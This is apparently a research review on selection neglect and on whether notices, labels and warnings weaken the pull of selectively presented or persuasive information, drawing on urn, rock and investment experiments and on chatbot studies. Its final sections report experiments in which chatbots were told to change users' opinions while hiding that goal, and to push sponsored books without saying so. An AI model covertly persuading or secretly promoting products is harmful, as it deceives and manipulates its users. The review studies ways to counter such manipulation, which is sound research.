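Most persuasion studies measure how far a message moves people, but not how far it should have moved them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference.

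This result does not show that readers failed to discount, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is no weaker because a machine wrote it. If the label had halved the shift to about 5 points, we could not tell whether readers had become more accurate or had ignored a good argument. Support for a policy also depends on values, and probability theory does not determine which values are correct. The study gives good evidence about influence, but we cannot use it to calculate the denominator of the discount index.

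### People misjudge what influenced them

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, give a reason not to rely on readers' own reports of whether selected information affected them, although asking would be simpler. They showed 278 people four Amazon products. For each product, participants read a description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, then whichever of the two they hadn't seen. Participants rated the product after each step, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings.

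AI summaries had much more influence when they came before the reviews than when they came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources disagreed, participants moved more towards the reviews. When participants ranked the sources by helpfulness at the end, they placed the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6 percent of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27 to 28 percent of cases.

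The rankings matched the more influential source about two-thirds of the time, so they were somewhat informative. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, though, because a review that confirms an opinion may be helpful without changing any rating. Wang and colleagues also had not planned this analysis. The study has no correct rating to compare with, because they had rewritten some summaries to reverse the verdict. Still, most of the mistakes involved people crediting the reviews when the summary had influenced them more, so a reader who sincerely claims to have ignored an AI summary may be wrong.

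### An experiment with a live chatbot

An experiment could combine these methods by using a working chatbot with a known pool of facts. Suppose participants ask it about fictional medical treatments, each equally likely to work for 25, 50 or 75 percent of patients. Ordinary software chooses the patient records, and the language model only puts them into words. Participants learn that half the chatbots check three records and show them all, while the other half check six and show only the successes. The researchers then compare conversations that show exactly three successes.

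| Group | What participants get besides the three successes | Correct belief that the treatment works for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | 49% |
| Vague warning | "Some chatbots leave out failures", shown with both kinds of chatbot | 49% |
| Complete records | Notice that the chatbot checked three records and showed them all | 75% |
| Successes only | Notice that the chatbot checked six records and showed only successes | 23% |
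| Matched information | The three failures as well | 23% |

The naive belief is 75 percent in every group. The discount index comes from the successes-only group, and the matched-information group shows whether participants can do the calculation when nothing is missing. Anyone in the complete-records group whose belief is well below 75 percent is showing blanket distrust. The vague warning gives participants no new information, so if their belief is at all lower than in the no-notice group, they are overreacting to the wording.

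Participants would divide 100 points among the three success rates, with payment for accuracy, and rate their confidence. They would then choose between the new treatment and a standard one that works for 60 percent of patients. The new treatment is the better choice with complete records, where its expected success rate is 68 percent, but not with successes only, where it is 50 percent. Questions about trust and the notice would come last, so that they don't remind participants of the notice before the other questions. Half the participants would give their first answers a day later, so that they have no earlier answers to repeat.

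Researchers should withhold the right answers from participants until the end of the study. Jones and colleagues found that participants who got feedback after each conversation followed a consistently accurate chatbot 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Those who got none followed the accurate chatbot 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. A study that gave feedback would therefore test whether people can learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable, which is a different skill from using a notice.

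The conversation is the hardest part to control. A participant may ask whether the treatment failed for anyone, and an honest reply would reveal the hidden records. Whichever rule it follows, the chatbot could answer every such question by saying it can discuss only the records on the screen. The researchers would also have to check the transcripts for invented patients and unintended hints, because a single extra fact would change the benchmark.

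## Do people discount when they are told the exact selection rule?

On average, people discount selected information about correctly when they know exactly how it was selected and the correction takes little arithmetic. When the rule is vague or the arithmetic is harder, many treat the information they see as if it were complete.

López-Pérez and colleagues tested how exactly people need to be told the rule. They ran the urn experiment described earlier with 186 students in Valencia, 62 in each of three groups. The computer showed every red ball but hid nine in ten blue ones. Each student kept the same urn for ten rounds of five draws. After every round, the student guessed whether 10, 40 or 60 percent of the balls were red and stated how likely that guess was to be right. A correct guess in one randomly chosen round earned €10.

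The groups differed only in what the experimenters told them about the display.

| What students knew | Guesses of "60% red" | Average guess in the last round | Students who won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 36.6% | 54.8% |
| The computer draws five balls and shows some of them | 53.1% | 51.0% | 46.8% |
| Between zero and five balls will appear | 56.6% | 49.8% | 38.7% |

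The three urns were equally likely, so "60 percent" was the right answer about a third of the time, and the average urn was 36.7 percent red. Students who knew the rule gave that answer about a third of the time, and their average guess was close to 36.7 percent. The others guessed too high, and did so more often as the rounds went on. The balls they were shown explain why. Over ten rounds, an urn with 40 percent red balls shows about 20 red balls and 3 blue ones, and even an urn with 10 percent red shows about five of each. Someone who takes either display at face value will guess 60 percent.

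The vague warning in the middle row had almost no effect. Students who knew that some balls were missing guessed "60 percent" nearly as often as students who didn't know, and the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of this size and only one session for each, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it would be very unlikely to miss one as large as the exact rule produced.

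The warning didn't make students less confident either. Average confidence was about the same in all three groups, and it rose over the ten rounds while the displays became less and less believable. The students knew that no urn was more than 60 percent red. A random sample of 23 balls from a 60 percent red urn would contain 20 or more red balls only about once in 200 tries.

Nobody had told these students which colour the computer favoured, so in the first round they had no reason to correct in either direction. López-Pérez and colleagues also calculate that someone who is unsure whether anything is hidden can reasonably come to believe that nothing is, because one red ball on the screen looks just like a single draw. But that argument doesn't hold for students whose urns really were 60 percent red, who should have grown suspicious but behaved no differently from the rest.

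When students didn't know the exact rule, those who did well on a test of careful thinking (puzzles with tempting wrong answers) were more likely to overestimate, because they followed the visible balls more consistently. Having studied statistics made no difference.

Even among the fully informed students, only 57 percent of guesses were the best available, and 16.3 percent fitted the visible balls better than they fitted the complete draw. The average guess was still accurate because the students' mistakes did not lean consistently towards red.

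### Participants who knew the rule and ignored it

Enke found much more neglect among people who also knew the rule. In the number task described earlier, the computer favoured numbers that agreed with the participant's first guess. Before starting, participants had to correctly answer questions about the procedure, such as which numbers the computer would always show after a guess of "above 100".

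In the round where the visible numbers averaged 130 and the correct estimate was 110, the median answer was 120. Over all eight rounds, such mistakes reduced participants' expected earnings on their estimates from €10.32 to €6.33.

Few participants consistently corrected halfway, although the median of 120 might suggest that everyone did. Enke estimated the degree of neglect that best fitted each person's answers. For 60 percent of participants, the best fit was either full correction or none. Only about half of the participants were consistent enough to have a stable approach, and 87 percent of those corrected either fully or not at all. The inconsistent participants also neglected selection, but by different amounts in different rounds.

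Enke ran several further experiments to test whether people fail to correct because they find the correction difficult or because they never think about the missing numbers.

In one of Enke's experiments, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random, so there was no selection bias to understand. Participants only had to remember that four more numbers existed and that these would average about 100. Many still averaged only the four they could see. When Enke directly asked other participants for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 percent answered correctly. So most people could do this part of the calculation when prompted.

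Another experiment made the visible numbers harder to average for some participants without changing the correction needed. Every low number was 70, but the high numbers were all 130 for one group and ranged from 104 to 150 for another, who might see 150, 104, 148 and 114 instead of four 130s. Both groups had to add the same missing 70s, but the group with varied numbers neglected them more, by between a quarter and a third of the full correction. The median participant in the other group corrected fully. Enke attributes the difference to the extra arithmetic, which took up attention that people needed to notice what was missing.

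The simplest remedy was a line on the screen that added no new information but reminded participants to pay attention to the balls they could not see. The median discount index rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and the average from 0.5 to 0.7. The smaller rise in the average suggests that some people still forgot the missing numbers or didn't know what to do about them.

Unlike the reminder, six practice rounds did not improve participants' performance, even though they learned the true answer and their earnings after each pair. They could see that they had been wrong, but the feedback did not explain why, and because of chance, even a perfect estimate would have missed the true answer in most rounds.

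### When the rule explains what is missing

In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes and colleagues gave everyone the same evidence and varied only the explanation of how it was collected. In one of their four experiments, 225 people directed a robot gathering rocks on an imaginary planet. Every rock it brought back was small and contained a substance called plaxium. Half of the participants learned that the robot's claw was too small to pick up large rocks. The other half learned that the robot used a camera to detect plaxium and had collected the first rocks that tested positive.

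The small claw fully explains why there are no large rocks, so their absence is no evidence about whether large rocks contain plaxium. The camera would have picked out large rocks if they contained plaxium, so their absence suggests that they don't. Accordingly, participants who knew about the camera thought plaxium less likely in large rocks than those who knew about the claw did. There was no clear difference after two rocks, when chance could easily explain the lack of large ones, but the difference was strong after six and after twelve.

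Another experiment tested the same reasoning by showing participants 20 small birds with "plaxium blood" and then showing some of them five other animals without it. Seeing the other animals made participants much less willing to extend the property to other species if they believed that the collectors had looked for small birds. It had little effect on those who believed that the collectors had screened animals for plaxium, because they had already inferred from the absence of other species in the sample that those species lacked it.

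People found it harder to combine the selection rule with information about how common each size of rock was. If large rocks are rare on the planet, a robot with a camera might find no large rocks even if all of them contain plaxium. Hayes and colleagues told 789 people that one size of rock was about six times as common as the other. Participants took some account of this, but not in the way the theory predicts, and three similar studies gave the same result. The predicted pattern appeared only when the experimenters raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and added a screen that illustrated it.

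These experiments show that people adjust in the right direction when they know the rule, but can't show whether they adjust by the right amount, because that amount depends on how similar each participant expects large and small rocks to be.

### Learning from other people's successes

*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) describes an experiment closer to the diet stories in the opening example, in which people learned from the results of others who had chosen to take a risk. An investment succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Participants saw one die and decided whether to invest. Investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so it was worthwhile on average if the chance of success was above 29 percent. Participants knew all of this. They could also look up the results of earlier projects with the same number on that die, but only those in which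 somebody had invested.

Suppose the participant's die shows a 6. The other two must add up to at least 16, which happens 15 percent of the time, so the investment is bad. But the earlier investors had each looked at a different die. If they invested whenever their own die showed 6 or more, 30 percent of the recorded projects with a 6 on the participant's die will have succeeded, which is just high enough to make the investment look worthwhile, even though the records are accurate.

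Someone who calculated correctly would invest only on a 9 or a 10, which is 20 percent of the time. In the last five rounds, participants with records of every project invested 28 percent of the time, and those with records of only the chosen projects invested 36 percent. In another group, one of the investors was a computer that saw all three dice and chose only successes. This made the records look even better, and participants invested 42 percent of the time. A selector that knows more can therefore do more harm to people who take its selections at face value.

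The excess disappeared when all the investors in a group looked at the same die. Selection then depended only on a number that the participant could see, so the records for each number were unbiased. Similarly, if a chatbot shows only diet stories from women and the reader knows it, the stories can still give a fair picture of how women do on the diet.

Barron and colleagues then tested individuals more closely in an online experiment with 1,000 people. Each participant made the investment decisions and chose whether to enter lotteries with stated odds. One set of lotteries used the true odds of the dice game, and another used the odds that the selected records implied. The lottery choices showed how each person would invest under either belief, whatever their taste for risk. Comparing them with the person's investment decisions amounts to a discount index based on choices instead of stated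 beliefs.

The average index was −0.09, so participants invested slightly more than they would have if they had fully believed the records. About 80 percent were at least partly naive, and only 3 percent matched the correct choices exactly. The index rose to 0.27 in a simpler game with two dice. Leading questions meant to make people think about selection did not help, and neither did an extra table showing how many projects earlier investors had chosen.

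Neglect of selection probably doesn't fully explain the low score. Participants who saw no records also invested too much in the game with three dice, which suggests they overestimated the odds. Barron and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a target of 17, where people without records came closer to the correct choices. Participants with records still neglected selection, though apparently less than before. Their index was 0.26, and 79 percent of them were at least partly naive.

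The laboratory experiment also had a group that was not told how the dice determined success. These participants invested even more than those who knew the odds and saw the same kind of records. A full explanation therefore seems to have reduced overinvestment, but far from eliminated it.

### Advertisements and atypical cases

Koehler and Mercer reported in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009) that mutual fund companies advertise their better funds, with a median performance rank between the 79th and 100th percentiles. Both novices and financial professionals treated the advertised results as representative unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. For a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the whole range of funds was enough to correct the error, although skill in statistical reasoning also mattered.

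López-Pérez and colleagues illustrate such a cue with an advertisement for two successful funds from a company that runs 28 others. Suppose each fund has an even chance of beating the market each year, by luck alone. If a company has only two funds, the chance that both beat the market three years in a row is 1.6 percent. If it has thirty, the chance that at least two do so is about 90 percent, so the same record is unremarkable.

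This cue is less exact than the rule in the urn experiment, because readers have to infer that the company picked its best funds. They can probably do so, since everyone knows what an advertiser wants. The students in Valencia didn't know anything comparable about the computer. Chatbot users may be closer to the students, because they don't know whether the system tends to favour successes, warnings or whatever the user seems to want to hear.

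A label can also fail when its meaning is clear. In *Insensitivity to sample bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed participants a single welfare case and described it as either highly typical or highly atypical. According to a summary by López-Pérez and colleagues, the case changed attitudes towards welfare recipients in general equally under both descriptions. Hamill and colleagues suggested that a vivid case reminds people of similar ones, and that these memories influence later judgements. If so, a reader could believe a label that calls a case atypical and still be misled by the case.

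### Why the results differ

To discount correctly, a reader has to remember that information is missing, know what kind of information it is, and work out how much difference it makes. Failing at any of these steps may lead to the same naive answer, so experiments with similar results can call for different remedies.

The students with the vague warning knew that balls were missing but not what colour they were. Telling them the rule gave them the colour, and they then only had to divide the number of red balls by the number of draws. Enke's participants knew what sort of numbers were missing, but many didn't think of them while averaging the others. A reminder helped because they were able to do the next step, adding a few 70s. In the investment game with three dice, people prompted to think about selection still had to calculate the odds for themselves, which they couldn't do.

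López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that harder arithmetic may explain why Enke and Barron found neglect even when participants knew the rule. The form of the answers may also have mattered. The Valencia students chose among only three values, so someone who made half the needed correction could still choose the right one, whereas Enke's participants gave a precise number. The students also had ten rounds with the same urn, and the evidence for the right answer grew over those rounds. None of these experiments varied the exactness of the rule, the difficulty of the calculation and the presence of a reminder together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

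### From urns to chatbot answers

The experiments with urns and rocks are good evidence that ordinary people understand selection, but weaker evidence that they will allow for it when reading a chatbot's answer. The participants had passed comprehension tests or could not proceed without reading the rule, and most had little else to think about. Someone asking a chatbot about a diet wants to know about the diet, and may never read a notice about how the system chose its examples.

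The material also differs in how memorable it is and how much people care about it. Red and blue balls are equally memorable and people have no strong opinions about plaxium, but a story about a parent who lost 20 kilograms is memorable, and the reader may already want it to be representative. The welfare experiment suggests that such stories are harder to discount, though it dates from 1980 and tested a description of one case, not a selection rule.

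The greatest difference is that a chatbot seldom has a selection rule as simple as the urn's. Its choice of examples depends on its training, the wording of the question and its search results, and its developers may be unable to describe the resulting rule exactly. An honest general notice would then resemble the vague warning that had so little effect in Valencia. A developer can state an exact rule only if ordinary software makes the selection, for example by retrieving every success from a fixed set of records.

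Suppose an AI finds that five of 40 dieters kept the weight off, and it describes only those five to the reader. If it adds "Some results may be missing," the reader is in the same position as the students who got a vague warning. "These are all the successes we found" is an exact rule, but the reader can't use it without knowing the total. "These are all the successes among 40 dieters" includes the total, but the reader still has to think of subtracting. If the AI adds "The other 35 did not keep the weight off," the reader gets the same help as Enke's control group, whose answers were close to correct.

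## Does the timing of a disclosure matter, and can people be trained to use it?

A chatbot can state its selection rule before an answer, after it, or days later as a correction. Bayes' theorem gives the same result whether the reader learns the rule before or after seeing the items. The order may still affect people's judgments, because they forget much of what they read.

Suppose someone working on the urn problem sees two red balls before learning which colour the computer tends to hide. They can still work out what was missing and redo their estimate if they remember what was on the screen, but not if they remember only that the urn seemed to be mostly red.

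Psychologists ask whether learning about a selection rule changes how people store items in memory (encoding) or only how they use them later (retrieval). *Are All Data Created Equal?* describes a theory in which people are "lazy" statisticians, who store individual cases and calculate only when a question comes up. Lazy statisticians could apply a selection rule they learned after seeing the cases, as long as they remembered enough of them accurately. People who weigh each item as it arrives would already have weighed the items using whatever rule they believed at the time.

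### When a late rule had no effect

*What do our sampling assumptions affect* (Ransom, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) reported two experiments that varied when people learned how a sample was selected. The explanation affected people's inferences when it came before they saw the items, but not when it came after. The material was abstract. In one experiment, participants saw small rocks from an imaginary planet called Sodor and made inferences about rocks of other sizes.

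Ransom and Perfors (2019) describe an experiment with the same design in *Exploring the role that encoding and retrieval play in sampling effects*. It may be one of those two experiments, so it doesn't count as separate evidence. They taught 999 people a made-up category called "Wuggams", which were rectangles that differed only in the position of a short line along the bottom edge. Participants saw four examples and then eight more, one at a time, and each disappeared before the next. Some participants learned that a helpful teacher had picked the last eight, and others learned that the eight came from boxes they themselves had chosen blindly. This explanation came either just before or just after the eight examples.

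Among people who got the explanation first, those who believed a helpful teacher had chosen the examples drew the category more narrowly, as in the rectangle game. A helpful teacher would have shown them if the category extended further. Ransom and Perfors report a Bayes factor of over a million, meaning the data are over a million times more likely if the effect exists than if it doesn't.

When the explanation came last, the two groups gave nearly identical answers, and the data were 42 times more likely if the explanation had no effect than if it had one. Both groups had narrowed the category, as though a teacher had picked the examples. They had apparently assumed from the start that the examples were chosen to be helpful, and those who then heard about the blind draws did not revise their conclusions. Ransom and Perfors advise teachers to explain as early as possible how they choose examples.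 They also suggest that learning later about a source's bias may not undo its effect.

### When people applied a late rule

Three experiments with familiar animals gave a more hopeful result. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, showed participants twelve small birds from a little-known island, all with "plaxium blood". Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely other animals, including a sparrow, a mouse and a lizard, were to have it too. The birds came either from a robot whose small claw could pick up only small birds, or from one whose camera picked out only animals with plaxium. As in the rock experiment described earlier, the camera gives people more reason to doubt that other kinds have the property.

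In the first experiment, 281 people read about the robot either before or after the main set of birds. Averaged over both timings, ratings were 5.15 with the claw and 4.38 with the camera, and the gap was widest for the animals least like small birds. Timing seemed to matter little, but the evidence for this was weak, because the data were only 2.8 times more likely if the robot's overall effect was the same at both times than if it differed.

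In the other two experiments, people had the harder task of replacing one rule with another. After seeing the birds, some participants read a warning that there had been a mix-up and the other robot had collected the birds. The warning told participants to disregard their previous conclusions.

| What participants believed about the robot | Average rating, second experiment (200 people) | Average rating, third experiment (560 people) |
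|---|---|---|
| Claw throughout | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| Camera throughout | 4.66 | 4.65 |
| Claw, then corrected to camera | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Camera, then corrected to claw | 5.43 | 5.53 |

Each corrected group ended up close to the group that had known the right robot all along. On a scale where 0 means keeping the old rule's average rating and 1 means matching that group, the four corrected groups score between 0.93 and 1.18. Unlike the discount index, this scale compares participants with each other instead of with the Bayesian benchmark, so it shows that the correction took full effect but not whether anyone's final estimate was right.

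The second experiment made switching easier by telling participants about both robots from the beginning and by including a ten-second reminder of all twelve birds with the correction. In the third experiment, Hayes and colleagues removed the reminder, and half the participants heard of the second robot only if and when they were corrected. People still switched, and knowing about both robots in advance made no detectable difference.

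### Do familiar categories explain the difference?

Hayes and colleagues think that people could use a rule they learned late because they already knew the animals. People could see that the sample contained only small birds, and they knew roughly how birds differ from mice and lizards. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments compared familiar with unfamiliar material while keeping everything else the same.

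People can use a rule that comes first even when the material is unfamiliar, as the earlier rock experiment showed. The difficulty must therefore lie in going back to the material afterwards, which suggests that memory is important. Hayes and colleagues kept each picture on the screen until all twelve were visible together, whereas each Wuggam vanished. "Twelve small birds" is also much easier to remember than the positions of twelve lines, and those three words are all someone needs to remember to apply a late rule about the robots.

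There is separate evidence that forgetting affected the Wuggam task. People who saw twelve examples that then disappeared extended the category about as readily as participants in a previous study who saw only four but could still look at them. Familiarity and memory may be parts of the same explanation, because familiar things are easier to summarise. To separate their effects, researchers could leave the Wuggams on the screen and hide the birds.

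The successful corrections came under favourable conditions. The correction came soon after the birds, and participants had to answer questions about the new rule, with the instructions repeated after any mistake. Research on retracted news stories, which Hayes and colleagues review, suggests that corrections work less well after longer delays. It also shows that a bare denial often fails. People who have read that terrorists caused a plane crash tend to keep relying on that explanation after a retraction, but much less so if the retraction supplies another cause, such as a faulty fuel tank. The mix-up warning always supplied another robot, so these experiments can't show what happens when a notice withdraws a rule without replacing it.

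Participants also did not choose which birds they saw. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people chose what to sample and then struggled to correct for the bias they had introduced. Chatbot users are often in that position because their own wording can affect what the AI selects, and they may find this bias harder to correct for than one caused by a robot's small claw.

### Training with worked examples

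*Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning* (Goswami and Hayes, 2023) summarises a study in which only about half of the participants drew clearly different conclusions under the two kinds of rule. Goswami and Hayes tested whether a few minutes of training would help the rest.

The training used a bag of 30 balls in three colours, some with prizes inside. In one version, two of the colours were stuck in the bag. Six balls of the remaining colour all contained prizes, and the lesson explained that this gives no information about the stuck colours. In the other version, the six balls were ones that had contained prizes in an earlier game. All six were the same colour, so the other colours probably had no prizes. Participants then practised on a second bag and received the correct answer after each judgement.

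The test problems looked quite different. In one, participants saw six dogs belonging to children in a town and judged whether other children there were likely to own cats or fish. The absence of cats meant nothing if an observer had seen the dogs at a dog park, but it meant a good deal if the observer had seen them on a day when children could bring any pet to school.

In the first experiment, with 201 people, those who had trained on one of the two rules distinguished between the dog park and the school more sharply than those without training. So the training transferred from coloured balls to pets, sports and journeys to work. The gain was small, accounting for about 0.3 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 3.8 percent for the selection rule and 71 percent for which item people were judging. Most of the improvement seems to have come from people learning to answer "equally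 likely yes or no" when the sample gave no information about the other categories.

People could do well in that experiment without understanding the rule. Each person trained on only one rule and then saw only problems of that type, so they could repeat the answer they had practised. In the second experiment, 170 people trained on both rules and had to recognise which one applied. Their overall improvement was not statistically significant.

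The 84 people who had shown no sensitivity to the rule beforehand improved significantly. Goswami and Hayes find this encouraging, but the gain may be partly a selection effect. They selected these people for doing badly on four problems. Some had probably done badly by chance and would have improved on the next four without training. The study had no untrained group for measuring that improvement, and nobody returned for a later test.

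The training was still more promising than Enke's practice rounds, perhaps because Goswami and Hayes explained the principle before asking people to practise it.

### Who uses the rule

Sensitivity to the selection rule also varies with ability. In the study by Hayes, Liew and colleagues, which found only half of participants sensitive, people with greater working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) were more likely to adjust to the rule. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer, were also more sensitive.

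The result for working memory makes sense, because a reader must keep the items, the rule and the missing cases in mind at once. But it is only a correlation, so it doesn't prove that reducing the load would help everyone. Careful thinking also doesn't protect readers who don't know the rule, as the Valencia urn experiment showed.

### Using the information on purpose

All this assumes that people who fail to discount information are trying to but can't. In *Intentionally Biased*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue that people often can set information aside but don't want to. The post summarises four studies from a paper of almost the same name.

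Two of the studies revisited well-known errors. One is that people who learn the answer to a quiz question overestimate how many others would get it right. About 70 percent of participants thought using the answer would make their estimates more accurate, so they probably weren't trying to ignore it. In the third study, people first said whether they would use the answer if they had it, and a random half then received it. Only those who had wanted to use it showed the bias. This doesn't prove that wanting to use the answer caused the bias, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who wanted to use it.

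The fourth study did vary the reasons people were given for ignoring evidence. In it, 571 mock jurors judged a man accused of two murders. The evidence was weak apart from a recorded phone call in which he confessed, and the judge told jurors to ignore the call. Many did when the judge said the recording was unreliable. More jurors voted guilty when the judge said the police had no warrant. But guilty votes fell when the judge also explained the consequences of allowing searches without warrants. According to Chicago Booth's *You Can’t Ignore What You Already Know*, the more detailed the explanation was, the more likely jurors were to disregard the evidence.

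The illegal recording really is evidence of guilt, so jurors who ignore it give up accuracy for a legal principle. Discounting selected success stories makes readers more accurate, which makes the unreliable recording the closer comparison, and jurors readily disregarded that one. This should encourage designers, provided that readers understand why the stories are weak evidence.

But not all selection neglect is deliberate. Enke's one-line reminder improved people's estimates without giving them any new reason to care about accuracy, so many had evidently forgotten the missing numbers rather than chosen to ignore them. A notice may therefore need to remind readers of what is missing and explain why it matters.

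### Where a chatbot should put the notice, and how to word it

None of these experiments used a chatbot, so applying their results to one is an inference. The safest place for a selection rule is before the examples, because an early rule worked with both familiar and abstract material. A system that retrieves records before it writes can put the rule in its opening sentence. The rule and the examples should also stay visible together while the user decides what to conclude, so that the user has less to remember. Early placement doesn't always work, though. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, many viewers who knew from the start that a video was fake still relied on it.

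A later correction should name the selection rule that actually applied and show the examples again. If it says only "Our earlier description of these stories was inaccurate," users still won't know how the stories were chosen. A better correction would be "These five stories were not a random sample. The system searched 40 records and showed only the successes." If the user's wording narrowed the search, the correction should mention that too, because people may not realize their question affected the selection.

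The wording should also include a reason. If readers see only "Please disregard these stories when judging the diet", they could rightly object that the stories are true and worth something, since they may show how people manage the diet. "The search would have found five successes even if the diet seldom worked" is better because it explains why the stories can't show how often the diet works.

A chatbot could train users with a short worked example the first time it shows selected cases. Goswami and Hayes's results suggest modest gains at best, mostly among people who don't already understand the problem. A single practice question could identify many of these people, and everyone else could skip the example.

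## Does labelling AI output as persuasive or sponsored weaken its influence?

Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can cut its influence on their political opinions by about half. Telling them only that it is an AI makes almost no difference. In a shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had a much smaller effect, and warnings about a biased writing assistant had no detectable effect. These studies used working AI systems, so they are closer to everyday use than the experiments with urns, rocks and birds.

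### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared three ways of introducing the same chatbot. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to win support for the policy with facts and expert opinions, and not to reveal that goal. It had no information about which introduction a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its messages to the introduction.

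One group saw no notice. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a line saying they would be talking to a chatbot, not a person. The third saw the same card with an added disclosure of intent. The disclosure said the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and would hide its goal, named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted the main part of its instructions. Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a shorter banner remained around the chat window.

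Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the AI label changed the result by only 0.06 points, and the data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. This is firmer evidence than the earlier study of labelled messages by Gallegos and colleagues, who acknowledged that their sample might have been too small to detect a slight effect. With the intent disclosure, support rose by about 6.8 points less than in either of the other groups.

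About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure did not correctly recall it afterwards. If the disclosure affected only those who remembered it, it reduced the shift among them by about 8.6 points.

The disclosure also harmed the reputation of the campaign behind the chatbot. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw the disclosure rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable (by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and gave more support to penalties against it (by 0.35). They felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale and found it more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. The AI label alone had no such effects. A campaign therefore has a reason not to disclose its intent unless the law requires it.

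Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out several limits of their study. They tested the disclosure as a whole, so they can't tell whether the goal, the method or the instruction to hide the goal mattered most. They used one model with one strong persuasion prompt, and chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. The effect may fade as people get used to such notices. Participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas in real life some people would read the card and leave.

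### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their results with a theory that Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. Over a lifetime, people acquire "persuasion knowledge", an understanding of how others try to influence them. Once they recognise an attempt, they interpret the message differently. For example, they see a striking statistic as one that somebody chose because it was striking. On this account, a disclosure helps only if it tells people something they had not already recognised.

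People learned little from the AI label, because even in the group with no notice, 98 percent knew they had been talking to a chatbot. In that same group, 29.5 percent falsely remembered seeing a label. Compared with the AI label, the intent disclosure raised scores by 0.71 points on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge. It also prompted more resistance, with 15.5 percent of people in that group using phrases such as "not convinced" in the chat, about twice the share in the other groups. People who saw the intent disclosure also sent slightly more messages, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

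This evidence fits the theory but does not prove it, because participants answered the questions about persuasion after giving their final opinions. Some may also have reported a smaller change because they had just read that the chatbot would try to change their minds and did not want to seem gullible.

### A general warning did about as much

People may not need to see the instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning on 3,208 Americans. It explained that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. It did not say that this chatbot was doing so.

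Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent) when results from two experiments were pooled. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbots argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. The outcome in the housing experiment included a decision about which of two charities should receive $100, so it did not depend entirely on people's stated beliefs.

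The second experiment also had a group that learned which way the chatbot would argue. This more specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, but the difference was not significant.

This seems to conflict with the urn experiment in Valencia, where a vague warning had almost no effect, but the students there did not know which colour the computer tended to hide. A person who spends three rounds hearing the case for denser housing can easily tell which side is missing. A general warning about selection may therefore be enough when users can tell from the conversation which side is being favoured, but not when a chatbot favours certain examples without their noticing.

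Neither political study gave the same notice to people talking with a balanced chatbot, so neither can rule out that the notice made people distrust chatbots in general. However, Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings caused no significant fall in trust in generative AI as a whole.

### Sponsored books

Commercial notices worked less well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search engine, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Software randomly selected one in five of the books shown to participants to be sponsored.

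In one version, the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books strongly without revealing this. In another, it promoted them just as strongly, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
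|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot promoting them, no notice | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot promoting them, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot promoting them subtly, no notice | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

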